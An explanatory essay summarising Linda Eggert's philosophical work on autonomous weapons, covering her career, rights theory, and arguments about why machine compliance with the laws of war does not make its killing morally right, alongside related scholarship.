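# Linda Eggert on autonomous weapons and rights

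## Eggert's career and the ideas about rights behind the work

Linda Eggert is a moral and political philosopher at Stanford University who writes about when people may harm others, mainly in self-defence, rescue and war, and more recently about what changes when a machine does the harm. Between 2022 and 2024, Eggert published four pieces on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In them, Eggert asks whether people may hand the decision to kill to a machine, and what happens to the rights of those it kills. Most of Eggert's objections would apply even if the technology worked perfectly, unlike the many objections based on its errors, such as failing to tell a civilian from a soldier. Eggert's arguments draw on a theory of rights that philosophers developed with human killers in mind.

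### Career

Eggert did a doctorate in political theory at Oxford between 2016 and 2021. According to *Linda Eggert*, an older University of Oxford staff profile, Eggert held a Technology and Human Rights fellowship at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy from 2019, spent a year at Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, and then spent a year (2021–2022) at Stanford's McCoy Center for Ethics in Society. Principia, an advisory firm where Eggert was a senior associate, says in its biography *Linda Eggert* that Eggert was also a research associate of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI while at the McCoy Center.

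In 2022 Eggert returned to Oxford as an early career fellow in philosophy, at the same institute according to LAS Art Foundation's *Linda Eggert*. Stanford then appointed them to their present post, a four-year assistant professorship in philosophy that began on 1 September 2025 (Stanford University, 2024). Stanford University's *Linda Eggert* lists "Ethics Beyond Consequences" among their courses for 2026–27, a title that fits most of what Eggert writes. They won the American Philosophical Association's Frank Chapman Sharp Memorial Prize in 2023 and 2025 for unpublished work on the philosophy of war and peace.

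Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, separately funds Eggert's AI work through a 2023 early career fellowship in its AI2050 programme, awarded for a project called "The Ethics of Delegating to AI". According to Schmidt Sciences' *Linda Eggert*, the project examines what of moral significance people might lose by removing human decision-makers, and whether they have a right to a human decision in some settings. In an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Eggert describes weapons and self-driving cars as the more concrete parts of a broader inquiry into how far familiar moral principles apply to agents that are not human.

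### The four pieces on autonomous weapons

- "Handle With Care: Autonomous Weapons and Why the Laws of War Are Not Enough", a discussion paper from Harvard's Carr Center, September 2022.
- "Autonomised harming", an article in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, online in July 2023 and in print in 2025.
- "Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'", a chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, edited by Jan Maarten Schraagen (CRC Press, 2024).
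- "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Rights", a chapter in *AI Morality*, edited by David Edmonds (Oxford University Press, 2024).

The order in which Eggert's papers appeared doesn't reliably show when they developed the ideas. Eggert (2022) wrote *Handle With Care* before the Oxford fellowship, signing as a Harvard fellow and thanking audiences at Harvard, Stanford, Zurich and Hamburg. Eggert (2023) gives an Oxford address in *Autonomised harming* and presented a version at the Institute for Ethics in AI in 2023. But they had already presented earlier versions at Harvard and in Amsterdam in 2019, so work on this paper, the most theoretical of these pieces, began at least three years before it was published. Only the two chapters from 2024 fall wholly within the Oxford period.

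### What makes a weapon autonomous

In *Handle With Care*, Eggert uses the working definition that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, presented to a meeting of experts in 2016. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can carry out two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them, without human intervention. Selecting covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, while attacking covers any use of force against the target, whether the target is neutralised, damaged or destroyed.

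The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon finds and strikes the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. It excludes a drone whose pilot watches a video feed and presses the trigger, however much computing keeps the drone in the air. If a soldier launches a drone over a valley to find and strike fighters by itself, that drone is an autonomous weapon, even though the soldier chose the valley. Eggert is mainly concerned with weapons that target human beings.

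Eggert's own term, *autonomised harming*, covers self-driving cars as well as autonomous weapons. It refers to harm where an algorithm, rather than a person, decides whether to harm and whom, so it excludes harm by remote control. Eggert uses "autonomy" to mean a large degree of independence from human agency, which a person earlier decided to give the machine. This differs from Kant's sense of autonomy as acting out of respect for one's moral duty.

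They also assume, for the sake of argument, that the machine's agency is its own and does not reduce to that of its designers or users. *Autonomised harming* concedes in a footnote that if it does, the questions become more familiar. This is a large concession, because a reader who thinks a weapon's choices are always ultimately those of the commander who launched it will find fewer new puzzles in the article than Eggert does.

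Diplomats have also struggled to agree on a definition. When Eggert was writing, the main forum for talks was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states restrict or ban particular kinds of weapon. A coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had been pressing for a ban since 2013. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) reported that the lack of an agreed definition was hampering the CCW talks, although the states had agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. The debate then turned to how much human involvement that responsibility requires, a question discussed using the phrase "meaningful human control". In December 2021 a review conference of the treaty ended without consensus on whether new law was needed, and *Handle With Care* opens with that failure.

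### Rights, and what can justify acting against them

Eggert works in non-consequentialist ethics, the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends on more than how good its results are. In the Schmidt Sciences interview, Eggert says that consequences are important but that rights and fairness matter too. *Autonomised harming* does not defend this starting point, as Eggert notes in its first footnote. A reader who thinks that fewer deaths is always the better choice will want such a defence.

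The basic idea is a right not to be harmed, which comes with a matching duty. If Ana has a right that Ben not stab her, then Ben has a duty not to stab her, and the right and the duty are the same relation. Eggert points out that self-defence depends on both. Ana may fight Ben off because she has the right and because Ben has a duty that she may enforce. This account is harder to apply when the attacker is a machine, because a machine has no duties.

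People can lose this right, and a person who has lost it is **liable to be harmed**. If Ben attacks Ana without cause and she breaks his arm to stop him, she does him no wrong. Liability here means that Ben has no grounds for complaint about the broken arm, not that he deserves it or is being punished. A harm can still be impermissible when the person is liable to it. If Ana could have stopped Ben just as well by shutting a door, then on some views, Eggert notes, breaking his arm would be impermissible because it is gratuitous, but it still would not wrong him. Whether an act is permissible is therefore a separate question from whether it wrongs its victim, and Eggert keeps the two apart throughout.

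When Eggert calls someone "morally innocent", they mean that the person still has the right. A soldier can be innocent in this sense.

Eggert uses a distinction from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson to describe acts against a right that its holder has kept. To **infringe** a right is to act against it, with or without justification, and to **violate** it is to do so without justification. Smashing a neighbour's window to reach a fire extinguisher while the street burns infringes the neighbour's property right without violating it, whereas smashing the window to steal the television also violates the right.

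The usual justification for infringing the rights of innocent people is that doing so is the **lesser evil**, meaning that it prevents a significantly greater harm. The harm prevented must be significantly greater because a right that gave way to any small gain would hardly be a right. The stock example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many philosophers think the bystander may turn it, and Eggert stipulates this. The person on the side track has done nothing to become liable, so their right is still in force when the trolley hits them, and their position is quite different from Ben's.

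It also seems to matter whether the person who causes a harm **intends** it or only **foresees** it. Eggert uses a standard pair of cases. A tactical bomber destroys an unjust enemy's weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill some civilians nearby. A terror bomber kills civilians on purpose, to demoralise the enemy. The number of dead may be the same. But if the civilians get away in time, the tactical bomber has lost nothing and ought to be relieved, while the terror bomber's plan has failed. Eggert acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how much intentions matter, but *Autonomised harming* relies only on the intuition that the two bombers differ. Even this intuition raises a problem for autonomous weapons, since it is unclear whether a machine intends anything.

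### Two views of killing in war

Theorists disagree about whether these principles hold on a battlefield. On the **traditional** theory of just war, war has its own moral rules. Soldiers on both sides may kill one another whatever they are fighting for, much as two boxers may hit each other, and the leaders who started the war are responsible for whether it is just. On the **revisionist** theory, the same moral principles apply in war as outside it. Just as an armed robber does not gain a right to shoot a guard who draws a gun, a soldier in an unjust invasion does not gain a right to shoot the people resisting it.

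Eggert reasons as a revisionist. In *Autonomised harming* they write that the same principles govern defensive force at home, on the road and in armed conflict, a view they rightly call "contested". They also rely on it a good deal in the papers on weapons. The laws of war give every combatant the same permission to use lethal force, so on the revisionist view a soldier can kill lawfully and still do a grave moral wrong. Eggert's example in *Handle With Care* is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where the invaders have the same legal permission as the defenders. A traditionalist would see a much smaller gap between law and morality in the same war, at least where soldiers kill soldiers. Anyone who rejects revisionism can therefore resist part of Eggert's case against relying on those laws without disputing anything about machines.

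### Compensation when nobody did wrong

Before turning to AI, Eggert wrote mostly about rescue by force, particularly humanitarian intervention, in which one state uses its army to protect people in another. Such operations tend to injure some of the people they are meant to save. In a 2018 article, Eggert distinguished these intended beneficiaries from residents who are in no danger and have nothing to gain from the intervention.

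In *Compensating beneficiaries*, Eggert (2024) asks what the injured are owed. For example, a foreign air force might bomb the depot of a militia that is about to massacre a town. The town survives, but one resident loses an arm in the blast. If the raid was justified as the lesser evil, there are two reasons to think that nobody owes the resident anything. The pilots acted permissibly, and the resident, who would otherwise be dead, is better off because of the raid.

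Eggert rejects both. She holds that the raid was permissible but infringed a right, and that a justified infringement can still create a duty to compensate. Permissibility changes who bears that duty. It need not be the people who caused the harm, so the pilots may owe nothing even though the resident still has a claim to compensation.

Eggert's reply to the second reason is more inventive. Compensation normally makes up the difference between how the victim fared and how they would have fared without the harmful act. By that method, the resident who lost an arm has suffered no loss, because the alternative was being massacred. Eggert argues that in such cases the right comparison is with what would have happened if people had done what they *ought* to have done, and calls this deontic counterfactualism. If the militia had not threatened the town, the resident would have two arms and would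 not have needed rescue, so by this comparison losing the arm is clearly a loss. The comparison also suggests that the militia should be the first to pay compensation, though it is unlikely to do so.

Others assign the duty to compensate differently. *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* (2021), a chapter in *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, argues that those who benefit from a permissible infringement have a special duty to compensate its victim. In the bombed town, those would seem to be the neighbours who came through unhurt. They can at least be found, but people who have just escaped a massacre would then have to pay for their own rescue. Eggert also cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for an international regime of "war torts", under which even lawful acts of war that harm civilians could lead to compensation.

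*Compensating beneficiaries* is about human soldiers, but its distinction between doing wrong and owing compensation also appears throughout Eggert's work on machines. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert argues that someone may owe compensation for what an autonomous weapon did even if no person, and certainly no algorithm, is morally responsible for it. Punishment, however, requires someone who is to blame.

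## Why obeying the laws of war would not make a machine's killing right

Many critics of autonomous weapons fear that machines will break the laws of war. The roboticist Ron Arkin made obeying those laws the test, saying that machines must follow the same laws as human soldiers or stay off the battlefield. Eggert argues in *Handle With Care* that this is the wrong test, because a machine could pass it every time and still kill wrongfully "on a massive scale". The laws permit a great deal of wrongful killing, and the reasons for tolerating it in people do not apply to machines.

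The two rules that matter most here are **distinction** and **proportionality**. Distinction requires each side to tell combatants from civilians, and forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. A machine might break this rule by mistaking a child with a toy gun for a fighter. Proportionality covers civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Critics doubt that anyone could write such a comparison into an algorithm. Eggert assumes for the sake of argument that someone could, and examines what the two rules would still permit.

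### The argument in steps

1. The laws of war permit some killing of people who have kept their right not to be killed. These include civilians who die as a side effect of an attack, even when the attack serves an unjust war. They also include combatants who have done nothing to lose the right, such as soldiers resisting an invasion.
2. Much of this killing is morally wrong, so a soldier can obey the law to the letter and still wrong the people they kill.
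3. There are good reasons for the law not to forbid it to human soldiers. Soldiers often cannot tell whether their cause is just, or which of the people in front of them have kept their rights. Some fight under duress or because their leaders deceived them, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives.
4. None of this is true of a machine. It does not experience the battlefield, and it cannot be innocent or culpable, so it has no use for an excuse.
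5. The law should therefore not extend to machines the permission it gives to soldiers.
6. It follows that a machine's perfect compliance with the laws of war does not show that using it is morally permissible. The better test is whether it would spare people who have a right not to be harmed.

Step 2 depends on the revisionist theory of war when it is applied to soldiers killed by other soldiers. Step 3 is easier to accept. Eggert's example is the Russian soldiers whose superiors told them they would free Ukrainians from "fascist monsters".

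Step 4 is strongest on self-defence, because a soldier who holds fire when unsure may die as a result, while only hardware is at risk when a machine does so. It is weaker on ignorance. Soldiers cannot tell who has kept their rights partly because the relevant information is not visible, and a sensor may be no better at detecting it.

### One strike, judged twice

Suppose one country has invaded another without just cause, and each has a shell factory next to a housing estate. Each side plans to bomb the other's factory. Each expects the blast to kill ten residents and to cut the enemy's supply of shells for two months.

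The two strikes are legally the same. Both target a military objective rather than the residents, so both satisfy distinction. Proportionality then depends on whether ten deaths are excessive compared with two months of lost shells, and the answer is the same whether the defender or the invader drops the bomb.

On Eggert's view, the strikes are morally very different. The residents on both sides have kept their right to life. The defender might justify infringing it as the lesser evil, if the shells lost to the strike would have killed several hundred people. The invader has no such justification, because its strike only helps an unjust invasion succeed. Eggert writes that "no harm is 'proportionate' to achieving a goal that is itself unjust". The invader therefore violates the residents' rights. It also violates the rights of any soldiers guarding the factory who were only defending their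 country, although the law treats them as fair targets.

If an autonomous weapon replaced the invader's bomber crew, the legal verdict would be the same. But the crew might have believed their government's lies, which would give them some excuse for what they did, an excuse that would not apply to the weapon.

### The people who launch the weapon

Eggert considers the objection that autonomous weapons are only weapons, used by people. An officer might launch one in the mistaken belief that the war is just, with no wish to hurt civilians and after checking that the expected harm is proportionate. If the law is right to let this officer fire a missile, it seems to have no reason to forbid them to launch an autonomous weapon.

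Eggert replies that there may be good reason for the law not to prohibit people from killing the innocent in war, but that this does not automatically justify a law permitting the autonomised killing of the innocent. This is logically correct, but it does not explain why the officer's excuse should no longer apply when the officer switches to an autonomous weapon. The officer is just as deceived as before and may face the same threat of punishment for refusing.

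The reply is stronger if it assumes, as Eggert does, that the machine's agency is its own. The officer's decision to launch and the machine's selection of a target are then separate things to assess, and the officer's excuse covers only the decision to launch. Even without that assumption, some of the excuses would be weaker, because someone who programs a weapon in peacetime, or launches it from a distant headquarters, has more time to think and less to fear than a soldier in a trench.

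### Reasons that do not depend on soldiers' minds

Eggert mentions two reasons for giving both sides the same permission that do not depend on fear or duress. The first is that it is often hard to establish which side has the just cause. The second is that, by convention, soldiers are not held responsible for the justice of their war, and some fear disturbing this convention because the system is already fragile. Eggert sets such considerations aside as "of no concern here", but they are a problem for the argument because they would still hold if machines replaced every soldier.

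If a rule allowed autonomous weapons to kill only people who have lost their right to life, Russia and Ukraine would each program their machines on the assumption that the other side's soldiers had lost that right. The invader would give up nothing, and each government would accuse the other of breaking the rule. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defend equal rules on these grounds. They argue that different obligations for the two sides would probably undermine compliance and politicise enforcement, and that more people would suffer as a result.

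*War by Agreement*, a 2019 book by Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman, defends equal rules for both sides by treating the laws of war as a fair and mutually beneficial agreement between states. On this view, the agreement gives soldiers on both sides a moral permission to fight as well as a legal one. States accept these terms partly because a country whose soldiers had to judge each war before fighting would find it harder to defend itself. That reasoning doesn't depend on what a soldier feels, and states could extend the agreement to machines if they found it useful.

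*Rights and Rules* (2022), Eggert's response to the book, suggests understanding the laws of war through a distinction from theories of justice, between fundamental principles and rules of regulation. Fundamental principles concern what people owe one another. People adopt rules of regulation for their effects, and a good rule may depart from the principles. This distinction explains how the laws of war can be worth keeping even though they permit wrongs. It also makes step 5 harder to defend. If the laws for soldiers are rules of regulation, the laws for machines presumably should be too, and then their effects on how states behave matter as much as whether machines have excuses.

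Eggert gives weight to such effects elsewhere. In *Law and Morality in Humanitarian Intervention* (2022), they argue that the law cannot enforce the moral demand to protect human rights during military operations with humanitarian aims because international law on the use of force is indeterminate and because stability is important.

A weaker version of Eggert's conclusion still holds. The state-level reasons count against giving the two sides different rules, but not against stricter rules for machines that apply equally to everyone. Enforcing a ban on machines that target people would not require deciding who started a war. However, the defender would have to give up these weapons too.

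### Double Divergence

Eggert took the idea of stricter rules further in the 2023 article on autonomised harming. There, Eggert argues that a machine often should not follow the same principles as a person in the same situation.

A person does not normally have to give up their own life to save five strangers. But a state must count its citizens' lives equally, so a regulator setting the rules for every self-driving car might have to make the cars minimise deaths, even when the passenger is the one who dies. Eggert leaves open whether it must. If it must, a car may not do for its passenger what the passenger could permissibly do for themselves. In war, by contrast, people and machines differ because soldiers may have an excuse for killing people who have kept their rights, while machines have none. Eggert therefore concludes that the principles for machines must be "considerably more restrictive".

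Eggert calls the resulting pattern **Double Divergence**. The first divergence is between settings. On the revisionist view, the same principles apply to people on the road and on the battlefield. Machines would have two sets of principles, because a car should minimise harm overall while a weapon should attack only people who are liable. The second divergence is between machines and people, because the car would follow different principles from a driver, and the weapon would follow different principles from a soldier.

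The first divergence may be smaller than it looks. Hardly anyone on an ordinary road has lost the right not to be harmed. A single principle, such as sparing everyone who has kept that right and otherwise doing the least harm, might support building both the car and the weapon as Eggert wants.

The claim about soldiers and weapons has a more serious problem, which is that excusing an act does not make it permissible. On Eggert's own revisionist view, a deceived invader who kills a defender acts impermissibly, even if nobody should blame them. It would be just as impermissible for a machine to kill the same defender, so the moral principle is the same in both cases and only the blame differs. It does follow that the *law* could reasonably be stricter for machines, since part of its leniency towards soldiers rests on their excuses. *Handle With Care* makes this claim, which is the more defensible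 of the two.

### What the law could say instead

Eggert considers four ways to change the rules. One is to keep the present laws for soldiers but allow machines to harm people only when the targets are overwhelmingly likely to be liable. Eggert thinks this "impossibly impracticable" because liability is so hard to determine and degrees of autonomy are so hard to define. It is also unclear what such a law would imply for the defender's strike on the factory, where the ten residents are neither targets nor liable.

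Eggert sees more promise in giving human rights law a larger role in war. Until that is feasible, states could let machines attack only objects, or let them use only non-lethal force on people, such as sound waves or lasers that do not blind. Both restrictions would apply equally to invader and defender, so they avoid the difficulty about whose cause is just. But the factory in the example is an object, so restricting machines to objects would give its ten neighbours no extra protection unless states also tightened the limits on side effects.

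Eggert takes no final position on banning autonomous weapons. They call lawful but wrongful killing "a key reason" for a ban, and say the case against deploying machines would be more urgent if machines could not meet stricter rules. But they also think rules could be worth having for weapons nobody should use, just as it makes sense to have laws for wars nobody should fight.

The United States, Russia and India have resisted negotiating a new treaty and maintain that existing law is sufficient. In a 2020 submission quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky, the United States said that the laws of war continue "to apply fully to all weapons systems". Eggert could agree, since a law can apply fully and still permit too much. A government could in turn concede that the law falls short of morality but answer that a stricter law would not be generally obeyed. Eggert's argument contains no direct reply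 to this, because it leaves out the reasons that concern states.

### Human rights law on the battlefield

Eggert is drawn to human rights law because it corresponds more closely to individuals' rights than the laws of war do. It would also cover machines used by police or in counterterrorism. Eggert's chapter "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Rights" is the first in *AI Morality* (2024), a collection edited by David Edmonds.

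How much this body of law would change depends on where the machine is used. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, examines six human rights obligations and principles that autonomous weapons threaten, starting with the right to life. In policing, that right means officers may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could meet these conditions, since it could not read a suspect's intentions or persuade the suspect to surrender.

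The same right gives much less protection in war. It forbids "arbitrary" killing, and Human Rights Watch accepts that in armed conflict an arbitrary killing is one that breaks the laws of war. On this reading, Eggert's proposal leads back to the laws of war. The invader's strike on the factory complied with those laws, so it was not arbitrary, and human rights law does not forbid it either.

Eggert's proposal must therefore be to change the law, and Eggert does call for rethinking how the laws of war and human rights law relate. Shany and Shereshevsky offer a possible route. Lawyers usually give the laws of war priority in battle because they are more specialised. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that human rights law could instead take priority on humanitarian concerns that nobody foresaw when states codified the laws of war. They have human control over weapons in mind. Extending this to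 the justice of a war would be much harder, because the existing law is designed to treat both sides equally.

In addition to reinterpretation, Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty that would, among other things, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This is close to Eggert's suggestion of limiting machines to targeting objects.

### Objections that do not need revisionism

Traditionalists about just war think soldiers may kill one another, but they can still deny that this permission extends to machines. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins treat soldiering as a kind of contract. Soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other agents who can reason morally, including about whether to use their permission to kill. A machine cannot do this, so an officer who sends one breaks the contract and disrespects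 the soldiers it targets.

This is close to Eggert's step 5 but starts from the opposite premise. Skerker and colleagues aim to explain why so many people find killing by machine repugnant, not to persuade people who reject the moral equality of soldiers. Their argument also concerns only soldiers, who have supposedly agreed to something, so it does not apply to the residents beside the factory.

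Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that machines might obey the laws of war better than people do, but they still oppose autonomous weapons. Their argument starts from the structure of those laws, which permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, and a machine built to use all the force the law allows would have killed him.

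Eggert thinks the legal permission to kill is too broad because it covers people who have kept their rights. Shany and Shereshevsky worry about what happens when nobody can decline to use that permission, even against soldiers who are fully liable to attack. They value choice itself, which they connect with human dignity, rather than compassion alone. This partly protects them from the reply that soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty, but not fully, since a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target can also shoot an unlawful one.

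They concede that if machines dramatically reduced death and suffering, that could outweigh the value of choice. They also concede that a machine that sometimes held its fire, as Orwell did, would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that any state plans to build one.

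## Whether a machine's decision to kill violates a right

Even a machine built to follow strict rules will sometimes kill the wrong person. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone over a valley to find enemy fighters, and it kills a farmer carrying a spade. The farmer had done nothing to lose the right not to be harmed. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert argues that it is surprisingly hard to explain how the drone could have violated that right, even though it seems obvious that it did.

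### Agency Without Duties

The difficulty comes from the tie between rights and duties:

1. The farmer's right not to be harmed corresponds to a duty that other agents have not to harm the farmer.
2. An agent violates the right only by breaching that duty.
3. Only agents with certain powers of understanding and control have duties. A drone lacks these powers, as small children and animals do.
4. The drone therefore breached no duty and violated no right.

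Adults who can act independently normally also have duties towards others, but an autonomous weapon has a kind of independence without those duties. Eggert calls this puzzle "Agency Without Duties".

The quickest response is that the commander or programmer wronged the farmer. Eggert accepts that this may be true in many cases, but asks what to say if a machine acts so independently that nobody can trace the death to a person's breach of duty. Eggert considers three answers and rejects them all.

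On the **Bad Luck Approach**, the farmer's death is like a death from lightning, a landslide or a shark. This fits the fact that a drone is not a moral agent, and it requires no change to the theory of rights. But it also implies that nobody wronged the farmer. Eggert thinks being hit by a self-driving car differs both from being hit by a reckless driver and from being hit by a trolley set moving by the wind. The distinction between a rights violation and bad luck matters in practice because victims of a rights violation usually have stronger claims to compensation. The argument is fairly thin, because Eggert mostly states what a theory of rights ought to deliver, and a defender of the Bad Luck Approach could deny that it must.

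The **Thomsonian Approach** drops step 2. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *The Realm of Rights* that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. The farmer would then have a full complaint and a claim to compensation, regardless of what the drone can understand. Critics attacked this feature of Thomson's view. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that no moral constraint applies to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right. Eggert finds the view "oddly appealing" for machines but doubts that it can work, because it would need a new category of agent that can violate duties but can't meaningfully fulfill them. The view also has a problem that Eggert does not mention. If boulders can violate rights, then everyone who dies in a landslide has suffered a rights violation, and there is no longer a contrast between such violations and bad luck.

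The **Moral Room Approach** addresses step 3 by designing the machine to act as though it had duties. The name comes from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, so well that people outside think the person understands Chinese. Mahi Hardalupas adapted it into a "moral room", where the rulebook produces moral decisions. A weapon designed this way could behave as though it knew that civilians have rights. Eggert objects that complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires while knowing what else one could have done. A machine that follows the rulebook recognises no moral reasons, so it does not act for them.

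A simpler problem with this answer is that acting as though one had a duty is different from having one. If the rulebook fails and the drone kills the farmer anyway, step 3 still holds and the puzzle remains. The moral room might be a good proposal for how machines should behave, but it doesn't explain what has gone wrong when they behave badly.

All three answers locate the wrong in what the drone does, and Eggert may set aside the commander too quickly. If someone releases a trained attack dog in a park and it mauls a child, the dog has no duties, but the owner has plainly wronged the child. Someone always releases an autonomous weapon, too. The commander may have taken every precaution and deserve no blame, yet still have acted against the farmer's right. Similarly, someone who hands a friend a drink without knowing that a stranger has poisoned it is blameless but has still killed the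 friend. Some philosophers would deny that this breaches a duty, because they think duties depend on the evidence a person has. For those who accept that it does, the puzzle is much smaller. It remains only where the launch is so loosely connected to the death that nobody who launched the machine can be said to have killed anyone, and a weapon sent out to kill people does not fit that description well.

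### Moral receptiveness

Eggert's dissatisfaction with the moral room leads to the most original idea in the article. "Some things should be difficult," they write, and choosing which of two people will die is one of them. **Moral receptiveness** is the capacity to recognise, understand and respond well to whatever makes such choices hard. It has at least three parts:

- *Perceiving* moral features as moral. A receptive soldier sees the farmer as someone with a right to life, where a machine might only register a shape that its rules tell it to avoid.
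- *Reasoning* about those features, which includes noticing conflicts between values, weighing them, justifying the trade-off, and doing all this in situations for which nobody has trained the agent.
- *Caring* about the answer, meaning a desire to get the decision right and scruples about the possibility of getting it wrong.

Caring is the main difference between a receptive agent and a perfect rule-follower. If a crew bombs a factory and kills ten residents to save several hundred people, the ten deaths are a real loss even if the crew chose correctly, and Eggert thinks something would be wrong with a person who wasn't troubled by them. Eggert leaves open exactly when receptiveness matters. It may be decisive in criminal sentencing and irrelevant to sorting recycling. It probably matters most in decisions about what is just, and in cases like the factory, where somebody infringes innocent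 people's rights as the lesser evil.

Eggert infers from this that people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements, as far as they can, only to agents who are capable of wanting to do the right thing. In support, Eggert notes that nobody would appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, that parents have a duty to raise children who can reason and feel compassion, and that some societies limit home-schooling on democratic grounds. A just society relies on its members being able to prefer justice to injustice, even while they disagree about what a good life is. Building agents that lack this capacity and giving them power over life and death may therefore be a wrong separate from any harm they do.

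One objection is that many humans aren't morally receptive either. Eggert replies that this only shows that not every human should make such decisions. That seems right, but the duty is less demanding than it appears, because it requires only a *capacity* to want to do right. A soldier who could care about the farmer but doesn't still has that capacity. An army that sends this soldier into the valley has complied with the duty, though the farmer may be no safer than with the drone.

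### Acting for the right reasons

Eggert builds on *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015), which raises two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to an algorithm, because it takes something like moral imagination or the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations. The second is that a machine would not act for the right reasons even if it made exactly the choices a good person would. Purves and his co-authors compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but is unmoved by the reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about sending such a soldier to war even if the soldier never killed unlawfully. Armies recruit some sociopaths by accident, but a policy of filling the ranks with them would be different.

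According to this argument, the problem lies in the reasons behind each killing. Eggert adds that other people are entitled to object because members of a just society depend on one another to be responsible agents. This explanation helps because it is otherwise unclear why a machine's lack of good reasons should concern anyone if its choices are flawless.

Both arguments have an awkward consequence, which Purves and colleagues accept in the case of landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A smart mine that spared civilians would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons, so it faces a moral objection that the ordinary mine does not. Eggert's duty has the same implication, since nobody entrusts a judgement to an ordinary mine. Purves and colleagues answer that the objection is only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and that sparing civilians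 may well do so. This answer is sound, but it shows that the objection may carry little weight when lives are at stake.

### The robot on the footbridge

If machines lack motives, some acts that are wrong for people might be permissible for machines. Eggert calls this the problem of **Perverting Permissibility**.

Many people who would turn the trolley away from five people and towards one would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop it, even though both acts kill one person and save five. A common explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means. Eggert suggests that at least part of the wrong lies in the person who pushes, and in what the act shows about them, rather than in what happens to the man. A robot has no motives, so that part of the wrong would be missing if a robot pushed him. If nothing else made the push wrong, the robot could permissibly do it, and it would be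 hard to see why people may not put the robot on the footbridge. They could then get round a moral prohibition by having a machine perform the forbidden act.

The tactical bomber and the terror bomber raise a related difficulty, because they differ only in their intentions. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a weapons factory and kills civilians next to it. An observer who sees only the wreckage cannot tell whether its target was the factory or the civilians. If hackers had directed it at the civilians and it hit the factory by chance, the killing was wrong. If it was attacking the factory for a just aim and had calculated that the deaths were unavoidable and proportionate, the killing might be justified as the lesser evil.

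Eggert gives two reasons why looking inside the machine may not help. Its workings may be too opaque to explain, though engineers could perhaps fix that. Or the machine may have objectives but no intentions, in which case there may be nothing for better engineering to reveal.

Eggert suggests solving the problem by relying on the rights of potential victims, for instance by programming weapons with the rule "never kill civilians". This rule doesn't refer to anyone's motives. Taken literally, it forbids both the tactical bombing and the terror bombing, because both kill civilians. It would even forbid the defender's strike on the shell factory, which Eggert's principles might justify. Programmers could weaken the rule to "never target civilians", but that version depends on the distinction between targets and side effects, which Eggert was trying to avoid. Perhaps a machine's objective is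 close enough to an intention for the weaker rule to work, but then the original problem was less serious to begin with.

The footbridge case has a more direct solution. If whoever put the robot there knew that it would push people into the path of trolleys, they planned to use the man as a means just as surely as if they had pushed him, and their motives can be criticised in all the usual ways. Eggert moves towards this at the end of the discussion, writing that whether to delegate such decisions is a question about what responsible agents owe one another. The loophole remains only when a machine does something that nobody planned or foresaw.

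### Who can complain

Eggert presents the lack of moral receptiveness as a pro tanto reason against letting machines decide whom to harm. A large enough reduction in deaths could outweigh it, so the argument alone cannot establish that using the drone is wrong. It is also unclear whom the drone's users would wrong. Eggert's examples of judges, parents and schools all concern people who share a society, whereas an army mostly kills foreigners. If the duty holds only between fellow citizens, then sending the drone wrongs the commander's compatriots and not the farmer, which is a strange result. The duty must extend to everyone the machine might harm, but Eggert's examples do not establish that. A better basis is Eggert's remark that AI may be unable to see people as having rights, because that is a failure towards the person it kills.

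On the wider reading, the farmer has two complaints, one about being killed and another that no morally receptive agent made the decision. The first is so much more serious that the second hardly seems to matter. The second matters more for the residents near the factory. If the strike was justified, they cannot say that it should not have happened, but their families could still object that nobody capable of understanding the sacrifice decided to make it.

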